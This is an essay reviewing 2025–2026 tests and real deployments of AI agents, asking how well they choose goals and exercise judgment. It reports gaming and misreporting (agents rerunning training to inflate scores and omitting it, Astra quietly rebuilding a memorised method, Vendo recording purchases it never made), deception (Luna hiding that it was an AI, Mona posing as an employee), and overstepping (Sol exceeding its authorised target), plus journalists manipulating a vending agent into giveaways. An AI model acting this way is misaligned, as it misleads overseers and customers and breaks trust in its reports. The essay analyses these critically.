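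When the index came out, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of its projects. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 per cent, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1 per cent, from when the judges had marked only 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, so the best current model can probably do more.

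These failures are mostly failures of execution, because the clients had already decided what was worth making. METR's time horizons depend on success rates falling as tasks get longer, but a model's success rate on the index stays flat or rises slightly with project length. Transcribing a piece of music is quick for a professional and still too hard for the models, while some digital art that takes a person hours takes a model minutes. Human working time is therefore a reasonable measure of difficulty in coding but a poor one across freelance work as a whole.

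The Center also tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge. It adjusted the AI judge until its overall pass rate on older models matched that of the human judges. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overrated the new ones. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges passed 6.25 per cent. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce a handsome picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was misshapen. A judge could catch this only by inspecting the 3D file in the right program. The agents doing the projects also usually overrated their own work, and results improved when a separate agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would.

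### Briefs that leave things out

Lee notes that in real workplaces it may be unclear which task needs doing, goals may change, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well. AA-Briefcase, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, includes some of these difficulties. Experts from firms such as Google and McKinsey wrote four projects, each several weeks long, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. An agent must complete 91 tasks using nearly 2,000 files, including more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages. The files contradict one another in places, and the people in them want different things. The library agent would face the same problem if the head teacher wrote to ask for Thursday evenings but last year's correspondence contained the choir's booking for Thursdays.

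Claude Fable 5 came first when AA-Briefcase launched in June, but it met every requirement on only 3 per cent of tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026). On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the requirements. Weaker models often missed important files or handed in unusable work. Stronger models more often produced a proper document that missed some requirements, including ones that the experts had hidden in the files.

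The results don't establish that the best models can do the work but can't tell whose demands matter. A model can miss a requirement because it never opened the email or because it read the email and gave it too little weight, and both mistakes are marked the same way. The stronger models passed about 55 per cent of the checks that depended only on the prompt and about 40 per cent of those that required five or more files. Scattered information made the tasks harder, but the models failed nearly half the checks even without it.

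Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff mark the results by hand, using the standards they apply to one another's work. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could leave the task to the AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that called for judgment.

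Work that earns a mark of 65 per cent can still contain a serious mistake. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A person who made the same mistake might have found the result suspicious and checked the settings. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many of Epoch's charts as examples but still produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read.

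In November, Epoch tested six models, including newer ones from both companies. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the standard Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

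That last weakness could do the most damage in an agent that works alone, because an agent that thinks its first draft is the best available has no reason to write another. Epoch's marks depend on its own taste, and another employer might like a chart that Epoch's designers find cluttered. The marks also understate progress a little, because before the October round Epoch removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one attempt.

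METR has begun to test judgment too. Newsroom America describes a task in which models designed new tests of AI ability, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results contrast sharply with those on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, where Kinniment and colleagues found that the models usually match or beat skilled people. However, they also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. An AI company would need its models to have both judgment and technical skill before it could hand its research over to them, and OpenAI reports that people remain central to its research.

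### Rediscovering a research result

Epoch's InnovationEval tests whether an AI agent can carry out a whole machine-learning project, from finding an idea to showing that it works. The agent starts from a strong existing method and has to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch compares the result with a recent paper by human researchers that the agent has never seen. The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes.

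*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes attempts at the task by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one specialised chip for 125 days. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gains on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying earlier methods.

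Both agents reported better results than their methods justified, because they had repeated nearly identical training runs many times. Training is partly random, so the same method scores differently from run to run. Suppose a new method scores the same as the starting method on average, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then beat the starting method's mean score by about one and a half points on average. An agent that reports only its best run will therefore appear to have made progress even if its method is no better.

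In the transcripts, both agents recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, so they had at least enough judgment to see that the reruns were worthless as evidence. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Owen and Bye aren't sure whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

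Epoch also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out during the study and both showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't mention this in its write-up. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Epoch then gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still could not match the paper's results.

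If a model falls short even when given the published method, part of the problem is execution rather than a lack of good ideas. Fable 5.1's judgment was also partly to blame. When an experiment fails, a researcher has to decide whether the idea or the code is at fault, and Fable 5.1 abandoned an idea that works.

The comparison is also hard for the AI because SDPO is a success that its inventors chose to publish, while most failed projects go unpublished. A human team with the same computing budget and starting point might often have achieved less than 15 per cent of SDPO's gains too. The result comes from a single paper, and Epoch plans to repeat the test with others.

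AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test with a looser assignment. The researchers got the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers from their authors and gave each question to an agent, along with six days and thousands of dollars for computing. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote. The researchers call this a *shadow evaluation* because the agent works on the same question as the authors without seeing their findings. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections.

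The two agents read the literature, set up the equipment and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They also proposed some directions that the expert reviewers found impressive, but dropped them because of poor or artificial data. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach again. The AI tools they used to review their drafts raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. When the AI reviews conflicted, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget for using the AI model, although it could see how much was left.

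The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and their assessments are evidence that the agents showed poor judgment over the course of a project. But they assessed only two papers, knew that an AI had written them, and may have favoured their own approach. The team includes well-known sceptics about rapid AI progress, and it recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. Those collaborators still don't agree on whether the agents lacked creativity or became stuck on an early view. A reader commented on the article that a long project tests the software around a model as well as the model. *The Horizon Gap* found much the same for long tasks in general.

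### Whose idea of a good idea?

Judging an idea before anyone has carried it out is quicker, and it keeps poor execution from affecting the result. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took this approach, starting with 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's scientific puzzle and background, and the researchers discarded any text that came too close to the paper's own hypothesis. Then 26 language models proposed their own hypotheses. The researchers sent each preprint's authors five contrasting ones to rate for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and whether they would adopt them. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

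The scientists gave the AI's ideas middling marks overall, and the lowest in social science. They were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even when they rated other ideas equally good. An idea's probability mattered more than twice as much to them as its novelty. Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to adopt an AI's idea, although they rated its quality no lower.

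Scientists don't often propose that something has no effect, and every model did so even less often. Bao and colleagues suggest that this is because scientists tend not to publish their negative results, and language models learn from what gets published. A model that has read only about library schemes that worked would have trouble predicting that another one will fail.

The scientists rated only AI ideas, so the ratings can't show whether a human colleague would have done better. The models date from around the time of o3-mini, which OpenAI released in early 2025, and most of them didn't reason before answering. The ones that did reason covered a wider range of ideas. The models never had to choose a problem, because the scientists had already chosen one in their own papers.

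AI judges did badly in the same study. Bao and colleagues asked three models to rate the ideas as the scientists had, and the correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35. The models rated nearly everything slightly above the middle of the scale. However, when the researchers trained a modest open model on the scientists' ratings, it predicted which of two biology ideas a scientist would think more novel 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Two human reviewers of the same conference papers agree on the better one about 61 per cent of the time, but that is a different judgment about different material, so the comparison doesn't show that the model is a better critic than a person. The model's result does show that a machine can learn a good part of what a scientific community currently likes, at least when given thousands of examples from that community.

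A more demanding test also has the AI choose the problem. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. The researchers then compared the proposals with the papers people in those areas published in 2026. A second language model split each paper and proposal into five parts (contribution type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan) and judged whether they matched on each part.

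Rare matches count for more. If a fraction *p* of human papers match another human paper on some part, that part has a weight of −log₂ *p*. The weight is 1 if half of the papers match and 3 if one in eight does. This stops an agent from scoring well just by proposing a new method, which nearly everyone does.

Human papers don't often match one another, scoring 13.6 per cent in machine learning systems, for example. The AI proposals averaged only 18 per cent of the human level, or 26 per cent when Zhong and colleagues compared the earlier papers each cited. The agents identified the problems researchers went on to tackle much more often than the approaches researchers took. Giving the agents a map of the whole field helped little, and producing up to 17 times as many proposals still left a large gap. Models that might have seen the 2026 papers in training did no better than older ones that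 couldn't have.

An agent with good taste could still score low on this test, because researchers follow fashions and funding, and an agent that spotted an important problem everyone else was ignoring would lose marks for it. Zhong and colleagues checked for this by having experts compare proposals with real papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so most of them probably weren't overlooked opportunities. Overall, the proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected chance of success. Several of the models were small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and the strongest models might do better.

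*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) offers weaker evidence in the same direction. It estimates an idea's impact from how often scientists cite similar papers, and puts AI ideas 21.3 per cent below human papers that built on the same earlier work. The difference was significant in all of the 12 fields except mathematics. But when the method was tested on human papers, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.155 with the papers' actual citations, and citations are themselves an uncertain guide to importance.

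### Games that don't state their goal

ARC-AGI-3 provides the best evidence against the view that AI needs to be given a goal. It is a set of simple video games without instructions. The player sees coloured squares on a grid, has a few controls, and must find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels add complications. The score depends on how many moves an AI uses compared with human players, so trying everything at random leads to a low score.

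When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name had scored 99.9 per cent by September, using fewer moves than the human benchmark on 96 per cent of levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, according to ARC Prize results that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz published.

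OpenAI's models got those scores with a setup adapted to them. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent. MindStudio, which sells software for building agents, explains in a blog post that the September setup kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next. It argues that this is fair if the commercial product does the same, but that it makes comparison with older models misleading. Even the lower scores are very large gains in eight months, and by the autumn it was no longer correct to say, as one might have in the spring, that AI couldn't work out an unstated goal.

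ARC Prize's own staff say that a perfect score isn't proof of general intelligence. For the question of choosing goals, the more important limit is that every game already has a goal, set by its designer. The player only has to discover that goal, and gets reliable evidence about it because a level ends when the player has won. In the terms of the regress argument, the criterion comes from outside the player.

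If the council hasn't decided between a study space and an archive, however, the agent can't find the right answer by exploring the catalogue, the bookings and the town. Even an agent that noticed every clue would have to propose something and see how people responded.

This difference can be overstated, because much of what people call deciding on a goal is finding out what they or other people already care about. The elderly resident wanted access to the registers before anyone asked her, and an agent with the skills that ARC-AGI-3 requires might have thought to find out why she came in. The skill is useful, and models barely had it a year ago. Towns are still much harder to learn from than games. A game responds at once and the same way every time, while residents take months to react, disagree with one another and sometimes change their minds because of the question. An agent also can't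 restart the town after a failed experiment.

### What a marking scheme can measure

Each of these tests needs a marking standard, which the test's designer chooses. The tests differ in how much they leave the AI to decide.

| Test | What people chose | What the AI chose | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | What to make | How to make it | A professional's version |
| AA-Briefcase | The projects and tasks | Which evidence and demands to act on | Experts' requirements, and comparison with other models |
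| InnovationEval | The measure to improve | The method | The gains from SDPO |
| Shadow evaluations | The research question | The hypotheses, the experiments and when to change course | The original authors' reviews |
| Scientists' ratings | The puzzle | The hypothesis | The ratings of the paper's authors |
| IdeaTaste | The research area | The problem, approach and plan | Papers from the following year |
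| ARC-AGI-3 | The goal, without stating it | How to discover and reach it | The designers' goal and people's move counts |

Of these tests, IdeaTaste leaves the most for the AI to decide, but even there the AI doesn't choose what makes a research problem worth solving. A good result in any of the tests shows that a system can meet somebody else's standard, which is very useful and is what most employers want. A bad result shows that it can't yet meet that standard, but may be weak evidence of how it would do against a different one.

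Developers can also train models towards a published standard, which can make it a less reliable measure (Goodhart's law). IdeaTaste partly avoids this problem because it can score today's proposals against future papers. But developers could still train models to predict research fashions, which would raise scores whether or not the fashions were sensible.

The criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues saw among developers also affects scientists. In an experiment described in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), scientists rated the same unchanged idea twice, and their judgments shifted. Bao and colleagues say their trained model captured what scientists like now, but a scientific community also argues about what it ought to like and revises its view as the field develops. They think this is much harder to build into a machine. Their experiment didn't test it,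 and it is hard to see how a fixed set of ratings could.

None of these tests cleanly separates choosing what to do from doing it. InnovationEval came closest to isolating execution. Epoch gave models the published method, so they didn't need a good idea of their own, and execution was still a problem. The scientists' ratings and IdeaTaste tested only the choice of ideas, because nobody carried the ideas out. But they compared the AI's choices with people's preferences and choices, which may be wrong about what will work. Zhong and colleagues mention earlier studies by Si and colleagues in which AI ideas had an initial advantage that narrowed once the ideas were put into practice. Ratings of untested ideas may therefore be biased in the AI's favour as well as against it.

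A better experiment would have the same skilled people carry out two sets of projects, one chosen by an AI and the other by experienced researchers, without knowing which was which. Other experts would compare the results several years later. The experiment would be expensive, and the AI would be long out of date by the time it ended.

Having people run the experiments for the agents would also remove part of what makes choosing difficult. In Simon's account, the architect discovers new requirements while designing the house. The agents in the shadow evaluations went wrong at a similar stage, when a disappointing result should have changed their plans. With people running the experiments, the agents would have better data to learn from and might well choose better projects, but the researchers would then have to work out how much of the improvement was due to the people.

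## Reports from AI systems at work in companies and laboratories

AI agents that run shops or help in laboratories are judged by whether customers buy what they offer or colleagues use their code, not by a marking scheme. But nearly everyone who reports on such work has a stake in how it looks. Companies describe the performance of models they sell, and journalists and bloggers mostly write about incidents that amused or annoyed them.

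### A shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to *Project Vend*, Anthropic told the model that it owned a vending machine, that it should make a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. People from Andon Labs, the start-up behind Vending-Bench, refilled the fridge.

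Claudius lost money, mostly through generosity. One customer light-heartedly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost and sold many of them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in its balance. It also handed out discount codes to people who pushed for them and gave some goods away. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. An employee pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish the codes, but was offering them again within days.

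Anthropic mainly attributes the return of the discounts to Claude's training as a helpful assistant, which had made it too willing to grant whatever a customer asked. Anthropic also found that memory was a serious weakness, and the pattern does look like goal drift. On the main explanation, though, the agent had one aim from its instructions and another from its training, and every customer who wrote to it appealed to the second. Similarly, in Arike and colleagues' simulated investment fund, appeals to helpfulness swayed the agents more than blunt demands.

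At the end of March, Claudius invented a colleague at Andon Labs, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what set this off.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did much better in its second phase. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, ran it. They could always see what they had paid for each item, and they had a web browser and customer-tracking software. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the shop opened branches in New York and London.

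One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up and became realistic. Anthropic compares the procedure to the checklists that help human employees avoid familiar mistakes. The improvement is partly due to the people who noticed which decision the agent kept getting wrong and wrote a rule for it.

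Anthropic also had another agent, Seymour Cash, supervise Claudius as the shop's new chief executive. Cash set targets such as selling 100 items in a week, and discounts fell by about 80 per cent. But Cash approved about eight requests for leniency for each one it refused, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so much of the generosity continued in other forms. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared its blind spots, and Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. More forceful prompts eventually stopped this.

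Anthropic's staff, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of haggling by the end of the second phase, which must account for some of the recovery. Those who still wanted to make trouble managed to. One employee proposed that the shop fix a price in advance for onions to be delivered in January, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958.

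Anthropic sells Claude, so it gains from showing that Claude can do a job. That makes its long list of Claude's failures fairly credible, and its view that the remaining problems are fixable a little less so. A harsher trial took place at the Wall Street Journal, where reporters had an incentive to make the machine fail because failure would make a good story. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a Hebrew version of the account by the reporter who stocked the machine, describes the same instruction to make profits and a budget of $1,000. Nearly 70 journalists had access. One of them took more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius, the AI agent running the machine, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a giveaway. It gave away almost all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that someone had convinced it to buy for marketing, and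 lost more than $1,000.

By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, considered running an office shop a solved problem. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes him as doubting that humans could do much better. Petersson's company builds and runs such agents, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he also spoke openly about a less successful trial. About 25 journalists at Fortune asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. It refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, which suggests that agents had become harder to fool since the Wall Street Journal's trial. But it also lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before. Petersson explained that the agent does well with a single task but badly with a hundred at once.

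### A shop on Union Street

Andon Labs began a bigger test in April 2026, when it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. It gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff. People had decided only that there should be a shop and that it should be profitable, so Luna had far more to choose for itself than Claudius did.

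After five months Luna had a little over $60,000 left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The AI alone had cost about $20,000, roughly as much as the shop's total sales. Sales averaged some $4,000 a month, short of Luna's own spring estimate of $6,000 to $8,000, which Observer reported. Poor choices contributed to this, such as charging $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from SFGate, a local news site, who found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon and compared its stock to white elephant Christmas gifts. A clerk there told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as though he ran the shop and an AI had a checklist.

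These results don't show how a person would have done with the same money. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and nobody ran a similar shop under a human manager for comparison. Sonnet 4.6 also isn't Anthropic's strongest model. Still, the contrast with the vending machine is suggestive, because customers there told the agent what they wanted, while in the shop it had to guess what would bring in people who had never asked it for anything.

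Luna's handling of its staff is a better test of drift. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and to consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna's response to the reminder suggests that it had lost the rule rather than rejected it. But the reminder came with a leading question, and a model trained to be agreeable might have recommended dismissal for that reason alone.

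Luna's leniency may also have been a choice. etailment describes 27 late arrivals that Luna let pass without a warning, while Stan describes months of warnings and extra training without any contractual step. Petersson approves of Luna's kindness to staff, although he has pointed out that more ruthless models made more money in tests. Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit but was pleased when it was kind at the expense of profit, so the company's goals went beyond its written instructions.

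Like the simulated traders in Vending-Bench, these agents sometimes carried out their instructions in ways their owners hadn't asked for. Luna didn't always tell job applicants that it was an AI, on the ground that this would deter good candidates. Mona, an agent that runs a café for Andon Labs in Stockholm, posed as one of the company's employees when it applied for an alcohol licence. Axel Backlund, the other co-founder, told Observer that a focus on the failures hides how capable the agents are. His company now has a commercial interest in that message, since in September it began offering outsiders the platform its own agents run on.

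### Research at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running agents for 3.1 working days for every day that a person worked. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

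The company benefits from both parts of that account. It sells the agents, so fast progress is good for business, and it wants the public to believe that people remain in control. The division of labour is also weaker evidence about the agents' ability than it seems, because a company might keep people in charge of priorities even if its agents chose well.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens the agents produced. But a decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while the code for the project takes thousands of lines, so planning would look small by token count even if agents did a lot of it.

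Agents at OpenAI still need a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. By contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models complete much longer tasks unaided about half the time. The two results aren't directly comparable because they come from different models, tasks and measures of success. Still, one would expect a gap in this direction if colleagues leave more unsaid in their requests than test writers do in their tasks.

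OpenAI's figures for how often its agents succeed are also biased. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. It is often harder to tell whether an agent has suggested a more promising approach than whether it has fixed a broken program, so the exclusions probably removed many of the tasks that call for judgment.

Staff also choose what to delegate. A researcher who knows that agents are good at finding bugs and bad at designing experiments will have them find bugs, so their success rate will be little evidence of how well they design experiments. Success rates can also understate improvement, because researchers hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents. OpenAI found that delegation shifted towards longer and higher-level tasks during 2026, but success rates still generally rose from January to July.

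In November, OpenAI reported that most of its core ideas came from people. Some ideas about pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, came out of researchers' work with the agent. One researcher doubted that people would keep their advantage.

Credit of this kind is hard to assign. Suppose a researcher describes a problem to an agent, the agent lists ten possible causes, and the researcher sees that the seventh suggests a new method. The researcher will probably remember having the idea, which is partly fair, because picking out the seventh cause was the hard part. But Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were also confident about the reasons for their choices, and they were mistaken. The people who assign the credit at OpenAI are also judging their own contribution, and they work for a company that would like its agent to look clever. These two interests push in opposite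 directions, so they may partly offset each other.

### Ethan Mollick and Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He doesn't sell the model, but early access was a favour from the company that does, and he chose which trials to write about. His trials are useful here because he left much unspecified.

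Mollick asked Fable to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell people who sell equipment to local governments which park and water projects had funding before the projects went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick thought the plan was plausible, and he would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed it in at the end of a semester.

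Mollick stopped before launch because he feared that the business would take people's money and give them something poor in return, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Fable estimated that it had a 20 to 40 per cent chance. Fable had chosen a business sensibly, but Mollick had supplied the $20,000 criterion and the limit on his time, and he hadn't asked it to consider whether he would want to own such a business.

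He also asked Fable to do original research by finding an unsolved problem in the study of entrepreneurship, finding data, registering the hypothesis and methods in advance, writing the paper, and having other agents criticise it. Fable chose to study the cost of registering a company. When Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17 per cent, and when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50, they fell by about 17 per cent. Later records of business activity showed no comparable change, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little. Mollick judged the topic important and the design clever, and on a first reading he rated the paper better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students.

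But the paper runs to 182 pages, because Fable added a new analysis for every criticism from the other agents and never cut anything. Fable also did not register the study in any meaningful sense, since it kept the plans only in the project's own files and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

The agents in the shadow evaluations also tended to answer criticism with caveats. Adding a paragraph satisfies a critic without anyone deciding whether the critic was right. An author who cuts has to judge which objections matter and what the paper is mainly about, and may have to give up work that took a long time. An agent has less reason to be attached to work that took it minutes, so its failure to cut looks more like a gap in judgment than reluctance. Fable may instead have taken the instruction to have agents critique the paper as an instruction to satisfy them all. Mollick spent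 less than an hour on the whole project, and neither he nor anyone else has fully checked the results.

Mollick's most revealing trial concerned a course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading and an exam that his students called inhumane. Mollick asked for a version that would be fun and would teach people about poetry without punishing them. Fable's first attempt was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When he told it to make something beautiful, it produced a children's game with bells to ring. It also wrote confident accounts of why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered without considering what Auden had written about it. Fable hadn't noticed any of these problems, though each took minutes to fix once Mollick described it. He found it hard to tell whether the cause was a difference in taste, his own failure to specify what he wanted, or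 a weakness in the AI.

The three faults don't all have the same explanation. Mollick had asked for fun, so a course with tests didn't follow the brief. The children's game did follow an instruction of sorts, and only his reaction to it showed that he wanted something for adults. The omission of Auden's own opinions is harder to classify. Mollick apparently hadn't mentioned them, but a good editor working on a site about Auden's course would have thought to include them. Mollick was pleased with the finished site, and neither he nor the other AI systems he used to check it found major errors.

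### Complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it described the model as much better at understanding what users intend. According to OpenAI, Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the result. Earlier models sometimes mistook a mid-task correction for a new goal and lost the original request, but OpenAI reports that Astra keeps to the broader task. Astra can also keep notes and search the earlier record of a long session, so it depends less on repeated summaries. In a test with difficult or impossible tasks, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

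Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows new models on his blog thezvi, reached almost the opposite verdict on a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. He credited it with very high intelligence and very low wisdom. In his view, it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, and that it commonly expands a task beyond what the user asked. On one reading, OpenAI's agents in this year's Hugging Face break-in likewise pursued an assigned goal much too far, but did not set a goal of their own.

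Some of Mowshowitz's evidence is hard to dismiss, though he is a long-standing critic of how AI companies handle safety and the users he quotes are the ones who chose to comment. Every, a 30-person company that tests new models on its own work, reported that the model stopped too early when asked to build something from start to finish, and that nobody on the team who tried it switched back to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with". Epoch's tests on its own staff's work gave similar results.

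Other users were delighted, and they tended to have hard, well-defined problems. One had worked on a mathematics project with Claude Opus 5.5 for two months before Astra finished it. Several recommended running Astra under another model that would give it limited jobs and keep it from wandering. In this setup, the other model keeps track of the broad aim while Astra carries out the individual tasks.

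OpenAI and Mowshowitz may both be right, because their judgments concern different versions and a model can stay within its permissions while misreading the request. On one outside benchmark, Astra scored four times as high as Fable on alignment, largely because it asked before acting and didn't leak personal data. Astra also leads TasteVal, a test of taste in designing experiments, although Mowshowitz suspects that it measures something narrower than taste and that some of its content may have leaked to the model. Users who want a model to work out the point of a vague request would learn little from either score.

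### Two large projects

The best evidence that agents can keep pursuing a large goal is the prototype operating system, the basic software that runs a computer, that Claude Fable 5.2 and its team of more than 1,000 agents built in eight days. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had a strong incentive to publicize the project. If the Hindustan Times described it accurately, it counts strongly against any general claim that agents lose track of their goal during long tasks, because eight days is a long time for so many agents to keep working on parts that have to fit together.

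However, an operating system is a favourable target. Programmers have built many of them and written at length about how, and a computer can check at every stage whether the system starts and runs programs. The purpose of an operating system was also already clear. Running a single shop with a few employees required much less coordination but left Luna with much more to decide.

In the other case, the AI systems came closer to choosing what to look for. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. If the agents had decided for themselves which patterns to pursue, this would be a striking example of research taste.

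CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied, in the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

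Mestre has an interest too, since his colleagues stood to lose credit for the discovery. If he is right about the guidance, people made the most important choice and the agents did an enormous amount of searching. Otherwise, the agents arrived within a day at something that a specialist team also thought worth pursuing, which would suggest good judgment. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does, so biologists couldn't yet tell how important the discovery was.
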